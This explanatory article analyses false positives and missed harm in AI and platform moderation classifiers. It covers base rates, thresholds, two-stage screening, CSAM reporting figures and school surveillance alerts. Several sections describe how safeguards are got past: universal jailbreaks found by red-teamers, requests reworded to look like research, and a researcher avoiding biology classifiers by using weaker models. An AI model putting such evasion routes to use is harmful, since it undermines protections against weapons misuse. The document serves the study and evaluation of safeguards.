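# Red-team testing of moderation classifiers: missed harm and false alarms in high-severity categories

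## What is a moderation classifier, and what counts as an error?

A moderation classifier is an automated system that scores content or behaviour for a defined kind of harm and triggers an action when the score is high enough. Social networks run these systems on posts, pictures and accounts. AI companies run them on users' questions to a chatbot and on the chatbot's answers. The harms they are meant to detect range from everyday trouble, such as harassment, to high-severity harms, which are so grave that a single missed case may matter: mass-casualty weapons, child sexual abuse, terrorism and suicide.

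Such a system can make two kinds of error. It can let through a request for help with a nerve agent, or block a pharmacology student's question about the antidote. In red-team testing, people or programs search for inputs that the system misclassifies.

### What the classifier takes in

In the simplest arrangement, a classifier scores one item at a time. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free service that does this. A developer submits text or an image and gets back an overall yes-or-no flag, plus a flag and a score for each of thirteen categories. The category for sexual content involving minors accepts only text. Hash matching, a different tool, detects known abuse images by comparing a file's digital fingerprint with a list of fingerprints from confirmed material. It misses new images because their fingerprints aren't on the list, so OpenAI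 also runs uploads through a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety non-profit.

The designer has to choose which parts of a chatbot conversation to score. An input classifier scores the user's prompt before the model replies. An output classifier scores only the reply. An exchange classifier scores the reply together with the prompt, because some replies look harmless without the prompt. It scores the reply in batches as the model writes.

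Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared an exchange classifier with an older pair of input and output classifiers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They tuned both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Testers then found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the older pair in 695,000 attempts, and 2 in the exchange classifier in 226,000. The exchange classifier therefore had about half as many vulnerabilities per attempt, but it used 50% more computation. Its rate is based on only two findings and could easily have come out differently, and the two systems guarded different Claude models.

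Image generators have more points at which content can be checked. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, lists checks on the prompt, on any picture the user uploads, and on the finished picture before the user gets it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks on its Fable models cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. Some systems also score accounts. OpenAI's system card for its GPT-6 Astra model describes closer review of accounts whose activity crosses a risk threshold, and the company may act on a pattern of escalating requests.

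### From score to action

A classifier takes in content and outputs a number. A linear probe is one of the simplest classifiers in use. For every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, a language model computes a long list of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant to get a total, *z*. The logistic function, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), converts *z* into a probability. Training adjusts the weights using exchanges labeled "harmful" or "harmless". Cunningham and colleagues average *z* over 16 consecutive tokens during training so that one odd word cannot flag a whole answer.

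Other classifiers are language models. Some learn from labelled examples, while the gpt-oss-safeguard models receive a written policy along with the content and reason about whether the content breaks it. This makes them easy to adapt, but OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can perform better.

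A high score means that the classifier is confident the content is unsafe, not that the harm is severe. In *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025), experts graded 988 chatbot replies from 0 (harmless) to 4 (extreme risk). The probability that classifiers assigned to "unsafe" correlated only weakly with these grades. An operator who acts only on the highest scores may therefore miss severe cases and catch mild ones.

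The threshold is the score above which the classifier acts, and one system may have several, each with its own action. At the mild end, the score only sets the order of human review, as in a Google tool for images and videos that OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* mentions. A chatbot can refuse a request or fall back, which means passing the request to a less capable model. Fable passes blocked biology questions to a model named Opus 5, but it blocks attempts to extract its reasoning without a fallback.

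OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* also describes human reviewers, who may dismiss a flag, ban the user or refer the case to law enforcement. The journalist Noor Al-Sibai quoted a 2025 statement in which the company spoke of police referral for "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". A wrong flag may lead to a slightly weaker answer or, if the reviewer also errs, a police inquiry, so a false-alarm rate means little unless one knows what a flag triggers.

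### Four outcomes and the rates that come from them

An item is harmful or harmless, and the classifier flags it or lets it pass. The invented counts below are for a platform that handles 10,000 messages.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 160 (correct flags) | 40 (misses) | 200 |
| Harmless | 98 (false positives) | 9,702 (correct passes) | 9,800 |
| Total | 258 | 9,742 | 10,000 |

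A false positive is harmless content that the classifier flags. A false negative, or miss, is harmful content that it lets through. All the usual rates divide one number in this table by another, and the divisor needs the most attention.

| Rate | Meaning | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, or base rate | harmful share of all traffic | 200 / 10,000 = 2% |
| Recall | share of harmful items that the classifier flags | 160 / 200 = 80% |
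| Miss rate | share of harmful items that it lets through (1 − recall) | 40 / 200 = 20% |
| False-positive rate | share of harmless items that it flags | 98 / 9,800 = 1% |
| Precision | share of flagged items that are harmful | 160 / 258 = 62% |
| Flag rate | share of all traffic that it flags | 258 / 10,000 = 2.58% |

People often mix up the flag rate and the false-positive rate, partly because the flag rate is so easy to get. An operator reads it straight off the logs, whereas the false-positive rate requires somebody to judge which items were harmless. The flag rate blends correct and incorrect flags:

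flag rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

With the numbers above, the flag rate is 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0258, or 2.58%. If the number of harmful messages doubles to 400 in 10,000 and the classifier doesn't change, it flags 320 harmful messages and 96 harmless ones. The flag rate rises to 4.16%, although both error rates stay the same.

Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05% on live Claude traffic, and in places they refer to these flags as false positives. The difference matters little at such a low rate, because false positives cannot outnumber flags. If nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-positive rate cannot be much above 0.05%. However, the flag rate does not measure misses, since a classifier that is switched off has a flag rate of zero. It is also an average over all users, which can hide differences between kinds of traffic.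 For example, the linear probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifier models did, although all were tuned to the same 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat.

Someone has to decide which items belong in the harmful row. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside its scope, and Anthropic sets that scope. Fable's scope includes much dual-use biology, meaning requests that serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. When a vaccine researcher's virology question falls back to the weaker model, the researcher loses a legitimate answer, but Anthropic doesn't count this as an error. Anthropic also blocks a safety margin of requests outside the scope that are very likely harmless, and it does count those as false positives. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public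 model we’ve ever seen* reports that in June 2026 the margin was wide enough to catch the question "What is protein?"

Testers also have to decide whether one item is a prompt, a conversation or an account, because the same week of traffic gives a different table of results for each.

### Moving the threshold

Take the same 10,000 messages and the same classifier, and change nothing except the threshold. These counts are invented too.

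| Threshold | Harmful flagged (of 200) | Harmless flagged (of 9,800) | Miss rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 184 | 588 | 8% | 6% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 160 | 98 | 20% | 1% | 62% |
| 0.8 | 110 | 20 | 45% | 0.2% | 85% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 catches 24 more harmful messages but also flags 490 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the messages are about. A miss rate is almost useless on its own, because a classifier can avoid missing any harmful messages by flagging everything.

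To compare classifiers, developers sometimes report the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. OpenAI reports areas of 0.950 for sexual content and 0.673 for self-harm instructions for its moderation service. This measure helps when choosing between models, but users are affected only by how the classifier performs at the threshold in use.

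Real systems show a similar trade-off. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risk, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. OpenAI reports that the system refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio had marked for refusal and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, compared with 66.2% and 99% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The miss rate therefore fell from 33.8% to 17.1%, while the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 4.7%. These changes reflect more than a different threshold, since the test also counts replies in which the model itself sidesteps the question.

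Reducing missed harm and false alarms at the same time requires a better classifier. When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology blocking in August 2026, it rewrote the rules behind the classifier, produced new training data and retrained it.

### Two-stage systems

Having a large model judge every message is slow and expensive, so operators often use a cheaper classifier to screen all messages first and pass only those that look suspicious to the large model.

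The final system of Cunningham and colleagues first screens each exchange with a linear probe, which needs almost no extra computation because it reuses activations the chatbot already computes. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built from a small Claude model, and the system decides on a weighted average of the two raw scores (0.55 for the probe, 0.45 for the classifier). The researchers ran the system in shadow mode alongside live traffic for a month. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, which is less than 1% of the exchanges the probe escalated. The system used about a fortieth of the computation that a full exchange classifier needs.

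OpenAI's first stage, which uses little compute, picks out content related to biology and chemistry or to cybersecurity. A reasoning model then decides whether the reply falls into a forbidden class. Escalation at the first stage only routes content to the reasoning model, so if a question about cell division is escalated and then cleared, that doesn't count as a false positive.

Screening with a smaller classifier first saves compute but misses more harmful items, because the larger classifier never receives what the smaller one lets pass. If the smaller classifier catches 95% of harmful items and the larger one catches 95% of those, the chain catches about 90%. Designers therefore set the first threshold low. In an earlier two-stage version, Cunningham and colleagues chose this threshold so that the smaller classifier flagged the vast majority of exchanges from past red-teaming.

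When each of several checks can block content on its own, recall rises but false alarms accumulate. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports recall on a set of difficult biology cases as 87.7% for the prompt check, 89.7% for the reply check and 94.8% overall. If "overall" means that at least one check fired, and if the two checks erred independently, the combined recall should be 1 − 0.123 × 0.103, or 98.7%. The reported figure is lower, which suggests that the two checks tend to miss the same cases.

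### Benchmarks, red-teaming and live traffic

A benchmark is a fixed set of items with known labels, so anyone who has it can rerun it on a new version and compare the results. When OpenAI tested its newest image system on a fixed set of adversarial prompts, 1.09% of them produced a forbidden picture that reached the user, compared with 1.64% for the previous system. The difference is not statistically significant, and the company warns that the figures do not represent ordinary traffic. The miss rate also depends on which prompts are counted. In 77% of cases the model produced a harmless picture, so there was nothing to block. If every blocked prompt would otherwise have led to a forbidden picture, the blocking layers missed 1.09% out of 22.99%, or nearly 5% of the forbidden pictures.

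Red-team testers don't work from a fixed set of items. They watch what fails, change their approach and try again, then report either a way past the classifier or how much effort they spent without finding one. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the cybersecurity safeguards of GPT-5.6 over several rounds and found universal jailbreaks in each, often within hours, according to OpenAI. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on most harmful questions in a domain. The institute's testers had feedback from the classifiers that a real attacker would lack. Even so, the safeguards' 80.6% recall on OpenAI's fixed cybersecurity set doesn't indicate how quickly testers would find such jailbreaks.

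After a repair, testers can add the attack that exposed the flaw to the fixed test set. OpenAI's own best automated jailbreak succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks before the fixes and on none afterward. This is good evidence that the fixes work against that attack, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

Monitoring live traffic captures the real mix of users and requests, which both of these methods lack. It gives a flag rate immediately but no miss rate, because nobody has labelled the millions of exchanges the classifier didn't flag. Cunningham and colleagues used all three methods: about 7,000 stored exchanges to compare designs, some 1,700 hours of human red-teaming against the final system, and the month of shadow deployment.

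### What sets high-severity categories apart

Confirmed cases are much rarer in high-severity categories than in areas such as spam. A classifier for biological weapons may run for years without one confirmed plot. Developers therefore have to use substitutes. OpenAI, for example, builds its evaluation set from borderline production conversations, cases its investigators selected, and synthetic examples of behaviour it has not observed. Rarity also lowers precision, so most flags can be false even when the false-positive rate is tiny.

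Misses and false alarms can both do serious harm, but the amounts can be very unequal. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *M* the harm from a miss and *F* the harm from a false alarm. Flagging does less expected harm when *p* × *M* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* is above *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss does 999 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.001, and the operator should block even a request that is 99.8% likely to be innocent. Anthropic made a similar argument when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, saying that misuse could be catastrophic. This calculation works only if the classifier's scores match the true probabilities. Someone must also put a number on the harm from delayed medical research, and there is no agreed way to do that.

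Some people who send harmful requests also try to avoid detection. This applies less to suicide, where the writer may be hiding nothing. But as Anthropic notes, a sophisticated actor who wants a weapon can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research, and a classifier has access only to the text, not the intent. The harmful requests in next month's traffic will therefore not be a random sample of the kind in the test set. Someone who finds a phrasing that evades the classifier will keep using it, so a classifier that misses 5% of harmful requests on the benchmark can miss nearly all of that person's requests.

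## Why do most alarms turn out false when the harm is rare?

Suppose an operator runs a classifier over 10 million conversations, and 1 in 100,000 of them is harmful. The classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 95 of the 100 harmful conversations and about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones. A reviewer who opens all 10,095 flagged conversations finds 95 real cases, so the precision is about 0.9%.

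This classifier correctly passes 99.9% of harmless conversations and wrongly flags the other one in a thousand. But there are almost 100,000 harmless conversations for every harmful one, so it raises about 100 false alarms per harmful conversation.

### Precision at different base rates

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the general result. Precision is the share of all traffic that is both harmful and flagged, divided by the flag rate:

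precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

Here is the same classifier, with the same two error rates, on different kinds of traffic.

| Harmful share of traffic | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 99.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 90.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 48.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% |

The top row is typical of a test set in which half the items are harmful, so a developer can truthfully report 99.9% precision for a classifier whose alarms will nearly all be false once it is deployed.

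Even if better recall let the classifier catch all 100 harmful conversations, precision would rise only from 0.94% to 0.99%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, roughly a hundredth of what it was. An operator can lower the rate by raising the threshold, but then the classifier misses more harmful conversations.

Recall cannot exceed 100%, so precision, the share of flags that are correct, cannot exceed prevalence divided by flag rate. In the trial by Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's two-stage system flagged 0.05% of live Claude traffic. Nobody knows how much of that traffic was harmful, but if it were 1 in 100,000 exchanges, at most 2% of the flags could be correct.

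People who work on these systems also overlook how prevalence affects precision. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) reviews the temporary rules that allowed companies to scan private messages for child sexual abuse material. It cites Thorn's statement that its classifier can reach 99% precision, and adds that this means a 0.1% false-positive rate. Both figures can be true only if roughly one item in ten is abusive. In the same report, Microsoft says it identified about 26,000 abusive items among the 9.6 billion it processed in 2024, or 0.00027%. If that were the true prevalence, a classifier with a 0.1% false-positive rate would flag 9.6 million harmless items to find at most 26,000 abusive ones, and its precision would be below 0.3%. The true prevalence is presumably higher, because Microsoft can only count what it detected.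 At ten times the prevalence, precision would still be under 3%.

Hash matching largely avoids this problem. The Commission cites an estimate that PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hash-matching tool, wrongly matches no more than 1 image in 50 billion. At that rate, scanning 9.6 billion items a year would produce about one false match every five years. Microsoft nevertheless reversed its decisions on 34 items. The Commission doesn't explain why, but a correct match can still flag a lawful picture if someone added that picture to the hash list.

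### What companies count as a false alarm

Five companies sent the Commission figures for 2023 and 2024. Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate an error ratio, and LinkedIn reported zero errors out of zero appeals. The other three each calculated a different measure.

| Company | Error ratio, 2024 | Counted as an error | Divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | hash matches that human reviewers did not confirm | items flagged automatically |
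| Meta | 0.12% (about 1,800 of 1.5 million) | items restored and account actions reversed | items Meta acted on |
| Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers | 13% | cases in which moderators took no action | cases flagged automatically as grooming |

Google's and Yubo's ratios are the share of alarms that were false, or one minus precision. None of these figures is a false-positive rate, which is the number of false alarms divided by the number of harmless items scanned. Google's ratio covers only hash matching, whereas Yubo's software has to judge new conversations, so it is likely to make more errors.

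Meta's ratio is the hardest to interpret. Users appealed about 76,900 decisions in 2024, and Meta restored about 2.3% of those items. The ratio counts every other decision as correct, including those that users never challenged and those where Meta wrongly rejected the appeal.

Even 13% is far below the 99% of alarms that were false in the worked example. Grooming may occur in many more than 1 in 100,000 conversations on Yubo. Yubo may also have set its threshold high, which would reduce false alarms but miss more grooming. Its figures fit either explanation because they don't include a miss rate, which is hard to measure in live traffic.

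### What the police receive

The companies send their reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American clearing house that forwards them to the police of the country concerned. Germany publishes unusually clear numbers. *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025), a press release from the interior ministry (BMI), the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) and the federal commissioner on child abuse (UBSKM), puts the 2024 total at 205,728 reports. Of these, 106,353 were criminally relevant under German law and 48% were not. A Bundestag paper gives 89,336 relevant reports for 2023, again about half of the total.

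The proportion has barely changed since. The journalist Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, found that in June 2026 the BKA was still receiving more than 500 reports a day from NCMEC, about half of them not criminally relevant. The European exemption that permitted voluntary scanning had lapsed on April 3, but Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced that they would continue scanning on other legal grounds.

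Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of the Bundestag for the Left party, calls the irrelevant half false reports. That is fair to someone whose private pictures strangers have looked at, but it is a poor measure of a classifier. The reports pool hash matches and classifier flags from many companies, and a picture may break a platform's rules and still be legal in Germany. Sweden told the Commission that some of the reports it receives don't describe crimes under Swedish law either. Google's 0.54% and Germany's 48% could therefore both be accurate for the same pictures.

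The share of false alarms depends heavily on the definition. Of 4,192 reports in Ireland, 852 (20%) turned out to be actual exploitation material, the police marked 471 (11%) as false positives, and the other 2,869 were neither. Counting only the reports that police marked gives a false-alarm share of 11%, while counting everything that wasn't exploitation material gives 80%. These figures come from a weak source, My Privacy Blog's *Germany's 2024 Report Exposes Chat Control's Fatal Flaw*, and probably date from before 2022, because the yearly totals that Ireland gave the Commission from then on are more than twice as large. The blog also puts the Swiss share at up to 80%, but gives no denominator or definition, so it can't be compared with the German or Irish figures.

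Counting police cases gives another ratio. Denmark received 10,918 reports in 2024 and opened 2,097 cases. The remaining reports weren't all mistaken, since several reports can concern one suspect.

### Alerts in American schools

Thousands of American school districts use software such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to scan what students write on school accounts, looking for signs of suicide or violence. The companies don't disclose their false-alarm rates. One of the few public figures comes from Lurye's (2025) Associated Press investigation, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, which used records from the district in Lawrence, Kansas. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues, including over 200 from homework. One student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that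 contained the words "mental health".

People had supposedly checked these alerts already. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, Gaggle says trained staff look for false positives before a school receives an alert, though students suing the Lawrence district allege that outside contractors do this work. The share of false alarms in the software's raw output is presumably higher than two-thirds.

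Even a very low error rate per message can produce false alarms for a large share of students over a year. Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, a repost of an investigation by the Associated Press and the Seattle Times, reports that nearly 2,200 students in Vancouver, Washington, were the subject of a Gaggle alert within a year. That was about 10% of enrollment. False alarms alone could produce a similar share. If a student writes 1,000 messages and documents a year, and the software wrongly flags 1 harmless item in 10,000, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%, assuming that the errors are independent.

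### Banned accounts on Instagram and Facebook

In 2025, tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned their Instagram or Facebook accounts, in many cases for child sexual exploitation. More than 500 of them contacted the BBC, and over 36,000 people signed a petition, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*. Meta acknowledged a fault affecting Facebook Groups but denied any wider problem. It often restored accounts after the BBC asked about them.

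Nobody outside Meta can calculate an error rate from this. The company said in July 2025 that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery relating to children. Dividing the 36,000 signatures by that number would not give the error rate, because some of the disputed bans were for other reasons and people can sign a petition without having lost an account. The 500 people who wrote to the BBC are also a self-selected group. Their cases show that wrongful bans happened and what they were like for those affected.

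*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that mistaken deletions were still occurring and that users could often appeal only through more AI.

### Setting a threshold by cost

A classifier with 1% precision can still be worth using if a miss does enough harm. The rule is still to flag an item when its probability of being harmful is above *F*/(*F* + *M*), where *F* is the harm from a false alarm and *M* is the harm from a miss.

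In the worked example, there are about 105 false alarms for each real case, so acting on all the flagged items is worthwhile if a miss is more than 105 times as bad as a false alarm. But acting has to be justified for each item separately, and the least suspicious flagged items are much less likely than average to be real cases. An operator who uses average precision to justify a threshold will therefore set it too low.

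The damage from a false positive also depends on what the operator does with the flag. As an invented example, suppose the damage is 10,000 units for a miss, 1 for a reviewer's glance at an innocent conversation, 100 for a wrongful suspension and 2,000 for a wrongful police search. Suppose also that each measure would prevent the harm equally well. The rule then gives a threshold of 0.01% for the glance, 1% for the suspension and 17% for the search. A conversation with a 2% chance of being harmful would justify the first two but not the search.

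False positives and misses usually harm different people. A false positive harms the innocent user, who may lose an account, a reputation or just a chatbot's answer, and it takes up a reviewer's time. A miss harms the victim, who in cases of child abuse often has no connection to the operator. Suicide is an exception because either error may harm the same student.

The operator feels the effects of missed harm and false alarms only indirectly. The BBC notes that Meta, like other large technology firms, has been under pressure from authorities to make its platforms safer. Banned users told the BBC that they could reach a human only by paying for a subscription, and that even this often didn't help. A company in that position has a reason to set its thresholds lower than it would if it bore the users' losses itself.

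### When human review is an answer

Operators reply that a false alarm does little harm if a person checks it before anything happens, while a miss can lead to a death. The Commission describes how companies can set a tool to miss as little as possible and have human reviewers filter out the additional false positives. School officials in Lawrence say that Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. A counselor in Vancouver told reporters that even a false alarm gave her a chance to get to know a student. The BDK, a German detectives' union, says that a considerable share of investigations into child abuse material begins with the companies' reports.

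This reply works for the German police, at least when it comes to reading the reports. On average, one report in two is criminally relevant, which is far above any threshold the cost rule would give for a brief look. It is less clear how much harm the scanning prevents. Patrick Breyer's *Chat control evaluation report*, a critique of the Commission's findings, objects that the Commission could not link the scanning to convictions. The Commission concedes that the data are insufficient for a definitive judgement on proportionality, but it points to thousands of identified children. Gaggle claims to have saved 5,790 students' lives between 2018 and 2023, but the EFF, a digital-rights group, points out that the company designed the measure itself.

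Reviewers also need enough time. If each of the 10,095 flagged conversations in the worked example takes five minutes to review, the total is 841 hours, or about nine hours for each real case. Nine hours is not much work to find a child in danger, but at that rate a service that handles a billion conversations a day would need more than 10,000 reviewers working eight-hour shifts.

Police forces can't expand like that. heise online's *Sexual abuse* describes BKA officials as already overwhelmed by the volume, and says the office forwarded cases to state authorities about 16,000 times out of 205,000 reports in 2024. In 2023, Swedish police ran a national operation to work through NCMEC reports they had not prioritised, some dating from 2018. If one of those reports concerned a child who was still being abused, the child waited up to five years for police to act, even though the scanning software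 had correctly flagged the material. False alarms that lengthen the queue can therefore cause misses that no test of the classifier will detect.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and because real cases are rare, most of the cases they confirm can still be false. Suppose they review about 95 real cases and 10,000 harmless ones, recognise 95% of the real cases and wrongly confirm 5% of the harmless ones. They confirm 90 real cases and 500 false ones, so about 15% of the confirmed cases are real. If they wrongly confirm only 1% of the harmless cases, that share rises to 47%. A second review improves it further only if the second reviewer doesn't repeat the first one's errors.

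This happened to Ryan, a former teacher in London whose name the BBC changed. Instagram banned him in May 2025 under its child exploitation policy, and he appealed. The BBC understands that a human moderator reviewed the case in June and confirmed the violation. Instagram restored the account and apologised at the end of July, then banned him again hours after the BBC asked Meta about him. An error ratio like the one Meta reports to the Commission would have counted his ban as correct until the end of July.

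The police can also skip the check. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) reports that the BKA accused a hosting company of distributing criminal child abuse material because of two legal YouTube videos, which the police had evidently not looked at. The BKA admitted the mistake only after Meister's outlet, netzpolitik.org, asked about it.

The damage a false alarm does also depends on whether the review comes before the consequences. In Lawrence, the software flagged pictures from a photography class as nudity and deleted them from the students' accounts. The students could show it was a false alarm only because some had copies on their own devices. Meta likewise disables accounts first and hears appeals afterward. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has called for fair appeals that let users give their reasons in writing and prioritize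 edge cases for human review. It also wants Meta to publish detailed data on disabled accounts, which would supply some of the missing denominators. Bell (2026), in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*, reported that the board had "due process concerns" about the bans.

An appeal cannot undo some consequences of an alert. Newsday reported that at least six students in Vancouver may have been outed to school officials because the software flagged what they had written about their sexuality or gender. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations under a state law on mental health crises. Some of these hospitalizations may have saved a life, but Sam Boyd, an attorney at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember them as traumatic and damaging. A mistaken hospitalization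 therefore does much more harm than an unneeded talk with a counselor.

In August 2023 a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee, whose friends had been teasing her by calling her Mexican, wrote in a school chat that "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's". Gaggle flagged the message, and the police arrested her that morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and her parents could not speak to her until the next day. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said that the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the message as a "teachable moment". But a Tennessee law passed that year required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which gave teachers little chance to read the rest of the chat and decide that the message was a bad joke.

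## Can a classifier be tested on intent it cannot see?

The Tennessee case at least included a longer chat to read. Often a classifier has only a single message, which can be the same whether or not the sender means harm.

Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot the same question, word for word, about how a certain toxin acts on the nerves, and one of them wants to poison somebody. A classifier that takes in only the text gives all 10,000 copies the same score, so it flags either all of them or none. Flagging them all raises 9,999 false alarms, while flagging none misses the poisoner. A larger model or more training data can't change this. Flagging at random doesn't help either. If the operator flags each copy with probability *q*, the false-positive rate is *q* and the chance of missing the poisoner is 1 − *q*, so the two always add up to 100%.

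By the cost rule, flagging all the copies does less expected harm if a miss is more than 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm. If each innocent person then spends ten minutes finding the answer in a textbook, the total is about 1,670 hours, which is far less bad than a death. But the poisoner can use the textbook too, so *M* should include only the harm that the block would prevent, which may be close to nothing for a textbook question.

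If *n* people send the same text and *h* of them mean harm, no rule based on the text alone can bring the expected harm below the smaller of *h* × *M* and (*n* − *h*) × *F*, where *M* is the harm from one miss and *F* is the harm from one false alarm. The sum of these minimums over all the texts people send is a floor that statisticians call the Bayes risk. A better classifier gets closer to this floor, but only information beyond the text can lower it.

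The wording of a question sometimes reveals bad intent, as when someone asking about a dose adds that it is for a neighbour. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of Claude, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, treats such openness as a sign that the person is not very sophisticated. Anyone who wants to avoid detection has good reason to write like people with harmless questions. A test made up of prompts with openly stated bad intentions will therefore overstate how well a classifier catches skilled people.

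Testers meet the same limit when they label their results. When a toxicologist and a red-teamer playing a poisoner send the same question and get the same answer, the toxicologist records a correct pass and the red-teamer records a miss. No classifier can get both right from the question alone. To avoid this problem, an operator can define the forbidden category without reference to intent, score more than one message at a time, or find out who the user is.

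### Forbidding content instead of intent

If a written policy forbids the toxin question regardless of why it is asked, all 10,000 copies get the same label, and a classifier can label them all correctly.

| How testers label the 10,000 copies | Classifier flags all | Classifier passes all |
|---|---|---|
| By the sender's intent | 9,999 false positives | 1 miss |
| By a policy that forbids the question | no errors | 10,000 misses |
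| By a policy that allows the question | 10,000 false positives | no errors |

Labeling items against the written policy makes testing much easier, because people don't have to guess the intent behind each one. But the test then measures how well the classifier follows the policy, so a classifier can score perfectly even if the policy lets a poisoner through or blocks every toxicologist. If the operator rewrites the policy, as Anthropic did when it narrowed Fable 5's biology blocking, the error rates can change even if the classifier and the traffic stay the same.

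Anthropic's threat report contains five case studies in which researchers used Claude for biology that could support weapons development. The company did not name the countries or institutions and withheld most technical details.

| Research | What happened at the classifier |
|---|---|
| Gain-of-function work (giving an organism new or enhanced properties) on chikungunya virus, planned at a military institute | It blocked the requests for help with a grant application |
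| Adaptation of avian influenza to mammals | The researcher used only Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers block such work on stronger ones |
| Immune-evasion genes of orthopoxviruses, which include smallpox | It did not block; Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
| An atlas of venom peptides and a program to optimise them | It let the work through almost unimpeded |
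| Computational redesign of toxins | It let the work through almost unimpeded |

Anthropic says that the venom and toxin work passed "by design". The classifier is meant to keep novices from developing known biological weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, whereas these researchers were working on new compounds, mostly with stated medical aims. A tester would count both projects as misses if labeling by the worst possible use, but not if labeling by Anthropic's policy. The orthopoxvirus application is harder to label because it proposed to confirm that deleting a certain gene weakens the virus, and knowing what the gene does is equally useful to someone who wants to preserve or enhance its effect.

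In the influenza case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic judges that the weak models gave mainly clerical help. Whether an answered message is a serious miss can therefore depend on which model answered it, and a label based only on the prompt omits this.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. It concludes that nobody can reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use areas, and that a classifier therefore "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". Volz's New York Times story, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, goes further than the company by referring to "potential plots", but it also reports that Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate. Sometimes users themselves don't know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of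 researchers employed by the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat assumed that their work was basic or defensive science, so even a classifier that could detect intent would not have flagged them.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and "some" had notable dual-use potential. These findings don't yield a miss rate because Anthropic doesn't give a number for "some" or a count of the messages involved. The five case studies don't yield one either, because Anthropic picked them for being notable.

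### Judging a session or an account

A longer record of each person's requests can distinguish people who ask the same question. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 engineers, one is building a weapon and needs help with five ordinary tasks. One in ten of the harmless engineers also asks about each task. A classifier that flags requests about just one of these tasks would flag the weapon builder and about 1,000 harmless engineers.

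The classifier could instead flag only engineers who ask about all five tasks. Harmless engineers also ask about these tasks together, because someone designing a delivery drone needs most of the same things. If 1 harmless engineer in 1,000 asks about all five, the classifier flags ten of them plus the weapon builder, so the probability that a flagged person is the weapon builder is about 9%. That is about 90 times higher than when judging by a single request, but most of the flags are still false. If harmless engineers chose their tasks independently, only 1 in 100,000 would ask about all five, and the probability would be about 91%.

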